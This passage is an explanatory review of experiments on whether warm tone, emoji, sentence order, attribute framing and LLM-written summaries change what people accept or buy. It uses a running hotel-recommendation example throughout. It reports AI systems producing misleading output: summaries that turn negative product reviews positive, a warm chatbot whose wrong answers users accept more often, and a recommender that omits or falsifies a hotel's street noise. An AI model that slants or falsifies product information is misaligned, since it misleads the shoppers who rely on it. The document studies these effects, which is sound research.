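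The athletes influenced what students thought of the razor, but only the arguments influenced how likely they said they were to buy it. Ratings of the razor were also less closely correlated with buying intentions among the students with nothing at stake (0.36) than among the rest (0.59).

It isn't always obvious what counts as a mere cue. In an earlier study of a shampoo advertisement, attractive endorsers influenced careful and careless readers equally. Petty and colleagues suggest that the careful readers took the endorsers' hair as evidence about the shampoo. A warm tone could also be evidence. When a family describes its own guesthouse, a friendly tone is some evidence of the welcome to expect, whereas a language model's friendly tone is evidence only about the model.

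### Liking the speaker

Petty and colleagues chose the athletes because students liked them. On a scale from 1 to 11, students rated the athletes 6.1 for likeability and rated the people from Bakersfield 3.6. A shopping assistant has no face, but it addresses users directly and can be pleasant to talk to, so users may come to like it and trust its suggestions more.

Before he worked on moods, Clore helped develop a theory that people come to like whoever is around when they feel good, even if that person isn't the cause. In experiments in the early 1970s, a happy or sad film or a hot, crowded room changed how much people were attracted to others. But Clore later wondered why, if the theory was right, people don't all fall in love with the paymaster. Customers may treat an assistant that greets everyone warmly like the paymaster, appreciating what it provides and otherwise ignoring it.

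### The same fact in kinder words

A recommender asked for a positive tone can also choose the terms in which it states a fact, which is called attribute framing. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", although each label implies the other. The study had 96 participants and used a seven-point scale, according to Coglode's short online summary, *Framing*. Unlike selective emphasis, attribute framing omits nothing, since a reader can work out the other figure by subtraction. It isn't purely a matter of tone either, since both labels are equally dry.

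The difference in ratings between the two labels shrank when people tasted the beef. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which a judgment is a weighted average of everything a person knows about the item. Suppose, for illustration, that people would rate the beef 6 from the lean label alone, 4 from the fat label alone, and 5 from the taste alone. If they give equal weight to the label and the taste, their ratings become 5.5 and 4.5, which halves the gap. With more evidence, the label has even less influence on the rating.

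In the hotel's case, suppose three guests in ten complain about the noise. "Seven in ten guests had no complaints about noise" is equally true and sounds better. Readers haven't slept in the room yet, so they have no experience of their own to average with this description. Photographs and guest reviews can replace some of that experience, so the more pleasant wording should most influence people who read only the recommendation.

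### When friendliness puts people off

The marketing researchers Friestad and Wright use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn over the years about sales tactics. They argue that recognising a tactic changes what it means to the customer. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until they connect it with the assistant's commission. On this view, the greeting in version B may make guests more likely to choose the hotel if they think the recommender is acting in their interest, but less likely if they suspect that the hotel paid to be recommended.

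People may also resist a message such as "Book tonight!" because it seems to limit their freedom to choose, a reaction that the psychologist Brehm called reactance. A pleasant tone may prevent this too. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a classification of persuasive language, cites evidence that polite wording softens the sense of imposition and that people comply more often when a request reminds them that they are free to refuse. "Have a look, and no harm done if it isn't for you" might therefore bring in more bookings than "Book tonight!", though it gives no further reason to book. But reactance may also make people want an item more if the threat to their freedom is a shortage, as in "only one room left".

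How readers react to enthusiasm also depends on what they are buying. Rocklage and Fazio studied emotional language in consumer reviews, using controlled experiments and about 100,000 Amazon reviews. Reviewers who expressed more positive emotion liked their products more, whatever the product. Readers responded well to this emotion when the product was for pleasure, such as music. They didn't expect it in reviews of practical products, where it made them trust the review less and view the product less favourably. The American Marketing Association's *In Love with Your New Blender* (2020) advises companies to ask customers to praise a song with feeling but to give reasons for liking a blender.

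Figures of speech in reviews follow a similar pattern. In *Wii Will Rock You!*, Kronrod and Danziger (2013) found that reviews with more figurative language improved readers' attitudes when the consumption was for pleasure, but not when it was practical. They contrast this with advertising, where figurative language helps in both cases, and attribute the difference to the conventions of reviews. It is unclear which conventions apply to a recommender, because its text appears in a shop, like an advertisement, but is presented as serving the reader, like a review. Enthusiasm about a blender should backfire if readers treat the text as a review. If they treat it as an advertisement, they may accept the enthusiasm but believe less of what they read.

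In laboratory experiments on customer service, Han, Yin and Zhang found that expressing positive emotion improved customers' opinion of the service less when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a human employee. A cheerful tone can make customers feel cheerful too, but they don't expect a machine to have feelings, and violating that expectation reduced the benefit. The effect also depended on whether customers wanted a friendly relationship or a businesslike exchange. These experiments measured opinions of the service, not purchases, and people's expectations of chatbots may have changed since.

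### Does emotional wording hide bad reasoning?

Pleasant language might also make readers less critical. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional wording from language models makes faulty arguments harder to recognise. They took 200 short arguments, 40 for each of five common fallacies. In one, ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, which mistakes popularity for quality. Four language models produced 800 emotional versions by substituting loaded words or adding a vivid image or personal story. For the ferret argument, a model asked readers to imagine the joy of watching the animals dart around the room.

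Three crowd workers, all native English speakers with some higher education, judged each of the 1,000 arguments. Each worker named the emotion they felt most strongly, chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

The workers found a fallacy in about 91 per cent of the original arguments and 86 per cent of the emotional ones. They were also worse at identifying which fallacy the emotional arguments contained. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. But the emotional versions were only 0.04 of a standard deviation more convincing, and most arguments of either kind received the lowest possible rating.

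| Emotion the worker felt | F1 score for detecting fallacies |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.53 |
| Anger | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.46 |
| Disgust | 0.46 |
| None | 0.44 |
| Sadness | 0.34 |
| Fear | 0.28 |

Workers who felt enjoyment were significantly better at spotting flaws in arguments than those who felt fear or sadness. Their lead over workers who felt no emotion could be due to chance. All three emotions went with higher ratings for convincingness, so workers who enjoyed an argument found it more convincing without being worse at spotting its flaw. However, Chen and colleagues could not assign these feelings at random, because workers often felt a different emotion from the one the model's text was meant to evoke. Some workers may have felt enjoyment because they spotted the flaw.

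The drop in fallacy detection may have other explanations. In a preliminary check, the rewriting preserved the original reasoning in 89 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues then removed the technique that often changed the reasoning, but if some of the remaining versions contained a different fallacy from the original, workers who named the new one would have been marked wrong. The experiment also included no sound arguments, so it can't show whether emotional wording made workers worse at telling sound arguments from fallacies or just more willing to accept any argument.

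Some product text does contain arguments like these. "Everyone is booking this hotel, so you'll love it" has the same flaw as the argument about ferrets, and a cheerful image of breakfast on the terrace might distract from it. But the main defect of version C is that it leaves out the noise, and readers can't find a missing fact by checking the text's logic. The false "quiet street" in version D isn't an error of reasoning either. Unlike the workers, whose job was to find fallacies, shoppers aren't looking for them. They may therefore miss more of them in any tone, and emotional wording would then make less difference to what they notice. The experiment gives more reason to worry about frightening text than about pleasant text, and little reason to think that either would sell many hotel rooms.

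### When tone should matter

The predictions in the table compare a warm text with a neutral one that gives the same facts. They are extrapolated from studies involving razors, reviews and telephone surveys, and only experiments on recommendations themselves can test them.

| Situation | Expected effect of warmth on acceptance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is cheap and easily reversed, such as a film for tonight | Increase | Readers have little reason to study the facts |
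| Readers have few reviews, photographs or other facts | Increase | Little else competes with the first impression |
| Readers already like and trust the speaker | Increase | They may extend their liking to the item |
| The item is for pleasure | Small increase | Readers expect and accept emotion |
| The purchase is expensive or important | Little or none | Readers go by the facts |
| The item is practical, such as a blender | Decrease | Enthusiasm seems out of place and lowers trust |
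| Readers notice a sales motive or feel pressed | Decrease | They discount the message or resist it |

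## Does tone alone change what people accept?

Experiments have not yet shown that a pleasant tone by itself makes people accept more recommendations. Readers find some tones more convincing or appealing than a neutral one, but in experiments that recorded which advice people followed or what they bought, a pleasant tone usually made no measurable difference. Most of these experiments were too small to detect a modest effect, and several changed other things besides the tone.

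### Films, hotels and toasters in six tones

*Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* measured what people think of a text, and it warns that tone may lead users to overestimate items. GPT-4 invented 15 films, 15 hotels and 15 home products, such as toasters and cameras, so that nobody could already know them. It wrote ten descriptions of each item, then rewrote every description in six tones: neutral, attractive, humorous, romantic, formal, and simple enough for a ten-year-old.

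Participants saw an item with two versions of the same description and compared them on ten questions, such as which one "is more convincing". They answered on a seven-point scale from one version to the other. Nine questions covered the seven goals of explanations, with trust split into competence, benevolence and honesty, and one covered interest in the item. Each participant judged 15 items, which covered every possible pair of tones. Excluding careless participants left 151 people for films, 170 for hotels and 149 for products.

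They then estimated how strongly readers preferred each tone to the neutral one. The table shows the results for "more convincing". Zero means no preference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Tone | Films | Hotels | Home products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Humorous | −0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Romantic | 0.07 | 0.37* | 0.49* |
| Formal | 0.03 | 0.42* | 0.44* |
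| Simple | −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

A value of 0.42 multiplies the odds of favouring that tone by about 1.5, which would turn an even split between two texts into roughly 60 to 40.

Tone mattered most often for hotels. Formal descriptions did significantly better than neutral ones on eight of the ten questions, and attractive and romantic descriptions did better on six each. There were only four significant differences for products and one for films. No tone significantly changed how honest the system seemed.

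The researchers had expected tone to matter most for films, because choosing a film is a low-stakes decision that viewers can base on impressions. They found the opposite, and suggest that people reading about a film mainly want to know whether the story suits them, while people reading about a hotel also want to imagine a relaxing stay. A formal tone may also seem professional, which suits a hotel better than a film.

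The number of significant results may exaggerate how unusual hotels are, because the researchers analysed each type of item separately and didn't test whether the types differed. On the question of which text was more convincing, all four richer tones did slightly better for products than for hotels. Films are the exception. The results for products also count against the prediction that emotional language backfires for practical things, since romantic prose about toasters and cameras did better than plain prose.

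The descriptions also differed in their claims. The neutral version of one advertised "a unique luxury experience", the attractive version "an unrivaled, lavish stay", and the humorous version a place that made Buckingham Palace "look like a budget motel". Readers may have responded to the bigger claims rather than the livelier tone.

Most importantly, participants in this study did not choose anything. Someone can find a hotel's formal description more convincing than the neutral one without wanting to stay there. Showing both versions together also draws attention to the wording, whereas a guest on a booking site normally sees only one.

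People's opinions of advice can be a poor guide to whether they follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide about a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic. Yet donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

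### Rating the same film three times

The lead researcher on the six-tone study, Okoso, went on to examine decisions. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) asked 292 people how much they wanted to watch seven invented films, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated the films in three phases:

1. They saw the title, genre, plot and poster.
2. They saw the same information with an advertisement in a neutral tone.
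3. They saw it with an advertisement in a tone that the researchers had assigned at random: neutral again, formal, authoritative, humorous or romantic.

The measure of interest is each person's average change between the last two phases:

tone score = average over the seven films of (rating in phase 3 − rating in phase 2)

If someone's seven ratings add up to 28 after the neutral advertisements and 31 after the romantic ones, the tone score is 3/7, or about 0.43 points per film.

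Ratings tended to rise in the formal, authoritative and humorous groups, but the five groups did not differ significantly (F = 1.60, p = 0.18). If tone had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. More than a third of the participants said the advertisements had not influenced them, often because the texts contained too little information relevant to them.

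The design could have hidden an effect of tone. Everyone rated the same films three times, and people who had already given a film a 4 twice may have given it a 4 again out of habit. They also knew the plot before they read any advertisement, so they had less need to rely on its tone. Neutral text always came first, but 59 people read neutral text in both phases, and their ratings show the effect of repetition alone. This comparison can't show whether a romantic text seems more vivid, or more overdone, to someone who has just read a plain one about the same film.

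Other features of the study could have exaggerated an effect. Participants could easily see that only the wording had changed, and some may have adjusted their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The advertisements also differed in how much they praised the film. The neutral one for a film called *Crimson Horizon* only named the director and the composer. The formal one called the director "esteemed" and said that the story was "sure to captivate and inspire", while the authoritative one promised an "electrifying score". This is like changing "a good breakfast" to "a wonderful breakfast" in the hotel example, so a difference between the groups would not have proved that tone was responsible. Even together, tone and praise made no significant difference.

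### How small an effect could the film experiment detect?

A result that isn't significant may mean that tone has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to find one. A common rule of thumb helps to tell which. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent level, researchers need roughly

n ≈ 16/d²

people in each group. Here d is the true difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. (The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.)

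The groups in the film experiment had between 47 and 74 people. With 55 in each, the detectable difference, d, is √(16/55), or about 0.54. The test across all five groups works somewhat differently, but this figure is a fair guide to its sensitivity. With a difference that large, about 70 per cent of the people who read the more expressive text would score higher on tone than the average person who read the neutral one. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, would take about 400 people per group. A large average effect on these ratings is therefore unlikely, but the experiment provides little evidence about a small one.

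Small effects can be worth a lot to a company. If 10 per cent of readers booked the hotel after reading the neutral version A and 11 per cent after the warm version B, the warm version would bring a booking site a tenth more bookings. But to detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 15,000 readers for each version, roughly fifty times as many people as took part in the whole film experiment.

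### Tones that please some readers and annoy others

Opposite effects in different groups can also cancel out in an average. In the film experiment, older participants tended to raise their ratings after formal advertisements, while younger ones raised theirs less or lowered them. The correlation between age and tone score was 0.31. Romantic advertisements showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation of −0.31. Both correlations remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, though age accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in tone scores in either group. Men also tended to respond better than women to romantic text, but that difference was less certain.

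Participants' comments are consistent with this. One person gave higher scores after the romantic advertisements because the language was richer and more expressive, while another found the language overdone and lost interest.

A recommender that knew each user's age might get more recommendations accepted by writing formally to older users and romantically to younger ones. The correlations don't establish that this would work, because age may be a proxy for something else, such as taste in films.

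*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested a related strategy with 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three anonymous drug companies as investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it matched its manner to their answers on a personality questionnaire, for example by using exclamation marks and emoji with a very extroverted person. The other half got plain statements in a flat tone.

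Matching the model's manner to participants' personalities did not bring them closer to its ranking. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company would have to move, so the distance was always 0, 2 or 4. On average, participants moved 1.22 places towards the model's ranking when its manner matched their personality and 1.25 places when it didn't. These results are consistent with a true effect of up to about 0.4 places in either direction.

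When the manner matched, 53 per cent of people changed their ranking, compared with 41 per cent when it did not, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of measures. The extra changes also did not, on average, bring people's rankings closer to the model's recommendation.

The same experiment did detect an effect when the model used the same evidence but tied its arguments to the participant's job, income or home life. Average movement towards the model's ranking rose from 0.98 to 1.48 places. But participants noticed this tailoring much more. It raised their ratings of how well the advice fitted their situation by 2.2 points on a seven-point scale, while the matched manner raised the corresponding ratings of communication style by only 0.5. The manner may have been too subtle to have a detectable effect, and participants did not invest any money. The manner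 also varied with the participant's personality, so the experiment tested whether a familiar manner persuades people rather than a warm one.

### Opinions and criminal records

Okoso and colleagues repeated their three-phase procedure with two other tasks, and tone made a difference in one of them. In that task, 338 people said how far they agreed with positions on disputed questions, such as whether zoos should exist. They read an AI-written argument in favour, first in a neutral tone and then in the tone assigned to them. Changes in agreement differed significantly between the tones (F = 4.40, p = 0.002). The only significant pairwise differences were between the humorous tone and the neutral, formal and authoritative tones.

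This shows that the procedure can detect an effect of wording, which makes the result for films a little more informative. But it isn't evidence that friendliness persuades. The casual tone, which the researchers defined as relaxed, friendly and conversational, was not significantly more effective than the neutral one. The humorous texts also changed more than the tone. One argued that cancelling student debt would be like a "financial spa day" for graduates, which may make the argument itself look silly. Even within the humorous group, some people said the jokes made the topic more interesting, while one found the enthusiasm excessive and became more cautious.

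In the other task, 215 people predicted how likely real defendants in Florida were to commit another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. They saw each defendant's age, charge and record, and then an AI system's risk score with its reasons. The tone of the reasons had no detectable effect on how much people changed their predictions (F = 0.17, p = 0.95). This is unsurprising, since the numerical score stayed the same and was a much clearer guide than the wording.

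Tone did affect how confident people were in their predictions (F = 2.52, p = 0.042), although no two tones differed significantly. Some participants thought jokes were inappropriate for such a serious subject, while others felt the casual version was like talking to a colleague.

A joke about a defendant, a romantic advertisement and a friendly greeting all differ in tone from neutral prose, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. None of the three tasks tested the greeting in version B of the hotel description.

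### Emoji and the order of sentences

Researchers can avoid the extra praise in the film advertisements by keeping the words the same and changing something around them. Freire, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *How Emoji and Explanations Influence Adherence to AI Recommendations*, did this with emoji. They asked 194 people to help a chatbot that was advising a user about a machine repair, home energy, a holiday and a restaurant. In each case the chatbot recommended one of two options, and participants said which they thought was better. Some saw friendly emoji in its messages, some saw reasons for its recommendation, and others saw both or neither.

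| What the chatbot added | Recommendations accepted, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.82 |
| Emoji | 2.71 |
| Reasons | 3.22 |
| Emoji and reasons | 3.27 |

Emoji made no significant difference, whether or not the chatbot also gave reasons. The reasons mattered more. Among people who saw emoji, those who also got reasons accepted about half a recommendation more, a significant difference. (The comparison between reasons alone and nothing at all narrowly missed significance.)

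Freire and colleagues go too far in concluding that designers can use positive emoji without worrying about their influence on decisions. With 48 or 49 people per group, the rule of thumb gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, or nearly half a recommendation out of four. The study would have missed the effect of an emoji that persuaded one user in twenty. Participants also made the decisions for somebody else, so they would not be taking the holiday themselves.

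An even stricter test kept every word the same and changed only the order of the sentences. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, recommended a film screening, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert to 122 people, explaining each in six sentences about matters such as price, travel and what the event offered. The same people had earlier written their own interpretations of various offers. A program used these to work out which kinds of information each person emphasised, then ordered the sentences to suit that person. For comparison, participants also saw orders based on another person's answers, on everyone else's answers, or on a language model's judgment of what would suit them.

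| Order based on | Questions answered correctly | Felt the order was natural | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own answers | 86.5% | 54.9% | 39.3% |
| Another person's answers | 66.0% | 27.9% | 41.0% |
| Everyone else's answers | 63.9% | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| A language model's judgment | 73.0% | 37.7% | 45.9% |

The personal order helped people understand and remember the facts, and they found it clearer and more natural. It did not reliably change whether they said they would accept the recommendation. The highest and lowest acceptance rates were less than seven percentage points apart, which could easily be chance. Each rate is based on only 122 answers, so differences of ten points could also have gone undetected.

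This study varied order rather than warmth, but it is relevant to the idea that text persuades because it is pleasant to read. Clearer text may also improve people's choices without changing the overall acceptance rate. The study did not measure whether the events suited the people who accepted them.

Slight evidence suggests that an assistant's conversational style can improve users' choices. In *Should We Tailor the Talk?*, Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju (2025) had 30 computer science students use an assistant to find research papers. The students selected better papers with a polite, unhurried assistant than with a fast, pushy one, particularly in physics, which they knew less well. But the polite assistant also explained more and waited for confirmation before acting, so its politeness may not explain the improvement.

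### Enthusiasm on a travel site

The experiments so far used invented films, anonymous companies or other people's problems. In *Persuasive or Neutral?*, Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025) studied paying customers of Tern, an American start-up that uses GPT models to plan trips. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they randomly assigned 282 users of Tern's chat assistant to one of three versions. One had instructions to be positive and enthusiastic, behave like a charming hotel concierge and use emoji where appropriate. Another had instructions to be neutral and expressionless, and the third had no instructions about tone.

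| Instruction about tone | Users | Bought a subscription | Clicked on a partner's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 86 | 13 (15.1%) | 17 (19.8%) |
| Neutral | 105 | 15 (14.3%) | 21 (20.0%) |
| None | 91 | 5 (5.5%) | 18 (19.8%) |

Users of the enthusiastic assistant wrote messages about 11 words longer on average than users of the expressionless one, so they may have enjoyed talking to it more. But they bought hardly any more subscriptions. Jirpongopas and colleagues report the difference in subscriptions as significant (p = 0.024), which must be an error, because their confidence interval (−0.87 to 0.74) includes zero and implies a p-value of about 0.87.

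Both groups bought more subscriptions than the users whose assistant had no instructions about tone. Enthusiasm can't explain this pattern, because one of the two groups had an expressionless assistant. The pattern may be due to chance, since only 33 people subscribed and a test across all three groups, using the counts in the table, gives p = 0.08.

The subscriptions were also for the planning service itself, at $5 for one trip or $29 a year. Someone might pay for an assistant because they enjoy talking to it, yet ignore every restaurant it suggests. Clicks on partners' links are closer to acceptance because the links were attached to pictures of the suggested restaurants and sights. The click rates were nearly identical in all three groups.

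The assistant also wrote new answers for each user, so the facts were not held constant. One enthusiastic reply promised "breathtaking natural wonders" and "a delightful drive". As with the film advertisements, any extra praise should have made a difference easier to find. But the experiment was small, and its results are compatible with an enthusiastic assistant doing anything from lowering the subscription rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 11, compared with an expressionless one. Either change would matter greatly to the company.

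### When a pleasant tone did have an effect

Some evidence suggests that tone does matter. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024) examined spoken product recommendations. Listeners found positive and neutral voices more persuasive than negative ones, and those who found a voice persuasive were more likely to follow its recommendation. Several said that a positive voice was comforting or sounded sincere. But positive voices had no clear advantage over neutral ones, so a negative voice may reduce sales even if a positive voice doesn't increase them. When the assistant read out negative reviews, a neutral voice was more persuasive, and people became more likely to avoid the product.

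The most troubling result comes from *The Decision to Verify* (2026), in which people searching for information with a chatbot agreed with its wrong answers significantly more often when it was warm. Agreement with correct answers also rose, but not significantly. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, and only seven participants mentioned it when asked for comments. The researchers conclude that warmth nudged people without their noticing.

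The sample was small, and warmth did not significantly reduce participants' overall accuracy. A reduction might be expected if warmth had made them much more gullible. Questions of fact also differ from recommendations, where the user's taste matters as well as the truth.

If the finding carries over, it matters most for version D of the hotel description, because more guests might believe the false "quiet street" claim after a friendly greeting. The experiments on warm training suggest that a warm assistant may also be more likely to make a mistake like this. A friendly tone could then lead to bad bookings even if it didn't increase bookings when the description was accurate.

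## Does a more favourable description change what people accept?

A more favourable description does change what people accept, at least in experiments where they lose nothing by accepting. When researchers change the content of an item's description, and not only its tone, more people choose the item or say they would buy it. The size of the effect depends heavily on which examples the researchers use. The best-known figure, that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary, comes from cases where the chatbot had made a lukewarm or bad review sound good. It is less clear whether the people who accepted more recommendations also made worse choices.

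### Two good points and two bad ones

Version C of the hotel description contains only true sentences but leaves out the noise. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, tested this kind of omission with films. Crowd workers read ten favourable and ten unfavourable reviews of each film and picked out short reasons to like or dislike it, such as "action-packed" or "quite corny and unrealistic". The researchers dropped films with fewer than four reasons of either kind. Every text made four points based on real reviews, and only the selection changed. A balanced text gave two good points and two bad ones, a favourable text gave at least three good points, and an unfavourable text gave at least three bad ones.

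To find out whether a slanted text leads people to a worse choice, the researchers also needed to know what each person would like. The 129 participants marked which of 400 films they had seen and whether they liked them. Three recommendation algorithms used these answers to rank the films each person had not seen, and the researchers divided the ranking into thirds. In each of twelve tasks, participants saw one film from each third, with its title, poster and synopsis. They imagined that they were travelling alone and could rent one of the three for free. In eight of the tasks, one film, chosen at random, had a slanted text and the other two had balanced texts.

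| Texts shown | Chose the film from the top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Balanced for all three films | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Favourable for the top film | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Favourable for the middle film | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Favourable for the bottom film | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Unfavourable for the top film | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Unfavourable for the middle film | 41% | 30% | 28% |
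| Unfavourable for the bottom film | 50% | 29% | 21% |

Balog and colleagues highlight that people chose the bottom film "almost 19%" more often when its text was favourable. This is a relative increase, equal to a rise of six percentage points, from 32 to 38 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of seven to nine points, so the rise may be due to chance. The middle film's rise of 14 points is less likely to be due to chance.

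Combining the three rows for favourable texts gives a stronger test. The researchers picked the favoured film at random, so people would have chosen it about a third of the time if the text had made no difference. They chose it (49 + 42 + 38)/3 = 43 per cent of the time. Each participant did four tasks with a favourable text, making 516 choices in total, and a ten-point gap would very rarely arise by chance in that many. Leaving out bad points therefore made people more likely to choose a film. Unfavourable texts had a smaller effect, lowering the average to 29 per cent.

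The effect of unfavourable texts also depended on their format. Half of the texts were lists with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon beside each point. For the other half, the language model PaLM turned the points into prose. The table gives the average over the three ranking positions.

| Format | Chose the film with the favourable text | Chose the film with the unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|
| List with icons | 45% | 24% |
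| Flowing prose | 41% | 34% |

Praise made people choose the film more often in both formats, but criticism made them choose it less often only in the lists. When the bad points were in prose, people chose the film about a third of the time, about as often as if they had read nothing against it. Balog and colleagues suggest that fluent text can hide differences that the icons make obvious. If so, readers might miss the noisy street even in version B of the hotel description, which mentions it in the middle of pleasant prose. However, each average is based on only about 258 choices, and the icons may have mattered more than the list format.

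### How often do summaries change a review's verdict?

Balog and colleagues slanted their texts on purpose, whereas Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models slant text without being told to. Their paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, is the San Diego study that news reports describe as finding a positive lean in summaries. They had six models summarise Amazon product reviews and news interviews, one text at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42 per cent of cases.

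That average includes the news interviews, where changes were more common. The average for product reviews alone was about 22 per cent, judging by the results for individual models, some of which Alessa and colleagues gave in a reply to peer reviewers.

Labels can change in either direction. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four of the models. Its figures for Amazon reviews add up to the following totals, as shares of all the reviews.

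| Model | Summary more favourable than the review | Of which negative to positive | Summary less favourable than the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 2.2% | 23.8% |

With three of the models, summaries became more favourable about as often as less favourable. With Phi-3-mini, they became less favourable more than twice as often. The most common change for every model was from positive to neutral. UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes the bias as a "positive framing". That description fits the examples in the shopping experiment described below, but not the reviews as a whole. The study therefore lends little support to the finding that TripAdvisor's summaries overpraise hotels.

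These percentages can still hide a serious problem, because only negative reviews can change from negative to positive. If one review in ten is negative, a model that turns 2 per cent of all reviews from negative to positive has reversed one negative review in five. Shoppers are likely to find warnings about defects in the negative reviews.

But some of these changes may be labelling errors rather than distortions. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' own star ratings for 92 per cent of 500 reviews. If it mislabels 8 per cent of reviews and, independently, 8 per cent of summaries, about 15 per cent of faithful summaries will appear to have changed the verdict, which is roughly the total for three of the models in the table. The errors are probably not independent, since a review that mixes praise and complaint is hard to label in either form. There should therefore be fewer false changes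 than this, but they could still be a large part of the total.

In one example from the preprint, a customer likes a tablet's wallpapers and apps, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and ends by saying they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative, which counts as a distortion. But a customer who returns a tablet presumably dislikes it overall, and the summary conveys that fairly well.

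Summaries also gave too much weight to the beginning of the text. In about 10 per cent of cases, the summary was noticeably closer in meaning to the first third of the original than to the middle third. If a guest's review starts with the breakfast and mentions the noisy street halfway down, the summary could omit the noise, as version C of the hotel description does, without anyone having decided to leave it out.

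### Seventy shoppers and the 32 per cent

To find out whether such changes affect buying, Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people to read either an original product review or a model's summary of it, and say whether they would buy the product. The products included headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers chose neutral or negative reviews that a model had summarised as positive, so the summaries were not a typical sample. The press release describes the changes as "extreme".

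After reading the summaries, people said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent after the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more for the same product.

The abstract reports that people were "32% more likely" to purchase, which is ambiguous:

difference in percentage points = 84 − 52 = 32

relative increase = 32/52 ≈ 62%

If buying had really become 32 per cent more likely in the usual sense, the share would have risen from 52 to about 69 per cent. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives less rounded shares of 83.7 and 52.3 per cent, which makes the difference 31.4 points and the relative increase 60 per cent. (The article also reports that the models hallucinated 60 per cent of the time when asked about the products. That figure is a coincidence: it comes from a separate test with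 questions about recent news.)

Balog and colleagues' "almost 19%" is a relative increase, equivalent to 6 percentage points. The "32%" is already a difference in percentage points, so the figures from the two experiments can't be compared directly.

The larger effect makes sense because readers of the summaries wrongly believed that a reviewer was pleased with the product, and they responded sensibly to that belief. This is closer to version D of the hotel description, with its false "quiet street", than to a text whose pleasant tone leads people to ignore a defect they know about.

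The summaries differed from the reviews in length as well as verdict. Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had used the 1,000 longest Amazon reviews the models could handle, with a median length of nearly 2,200 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. A short summary of a long review may be more persuasive simply because it is clear and people read to the end. The experiment compared only the original reviews with the mistaken summaries. Adding accurate summaries of the same negative reviews would have separated the effect of the false verdict from the effect of summarising.

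A peer reviewer asked for a related comparison with summaries written by people, who may also soften complaints. Alessa and colleagues replied that people can't summarise reviews on the scale at which shops now use language models, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That is a fair answer about deployment, but it doesn't help explain the 32-point gap, and an accurate machine summary would have cost no more to produce.

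The share for the original reviews is also strange, because participants said they would buy the product half the time after reading a review that was lukewarm at best. The product may have appealed to them anyway, but they probably said yes more readily than they would have paid. If so, both shares are too high as forecasts of sales, and the difference between them may also be too large.

### What a rare reversal does on average

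The result for 70 shoppers shows what happens when a summary reverses a review. To estimate the effect of summaries in general, we also need to know how often that happens:

average change in buying = share of summaries that reverse the review × change in buying for each of those summaries

Depending on the model, between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. At 2 per cent, the average change is 0.02 × 31.4, or about 0.6 percentage points. The experiment also used summaries that turned neutral reviews positive. Including those raises the share to about 4 per cent for each model and the average change to about 1.3 points.

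Even these figures are probably too high for summaries of this kind, because they were calculated as if every reversal were as persuasive as the extreme ones the researchers selected. They also leave out the summaries that were less favourable than the review, which presumably reduce buying. Since those were at least as common for most models, the overall effect of the summaries on sales could be close to zero, or even negative.

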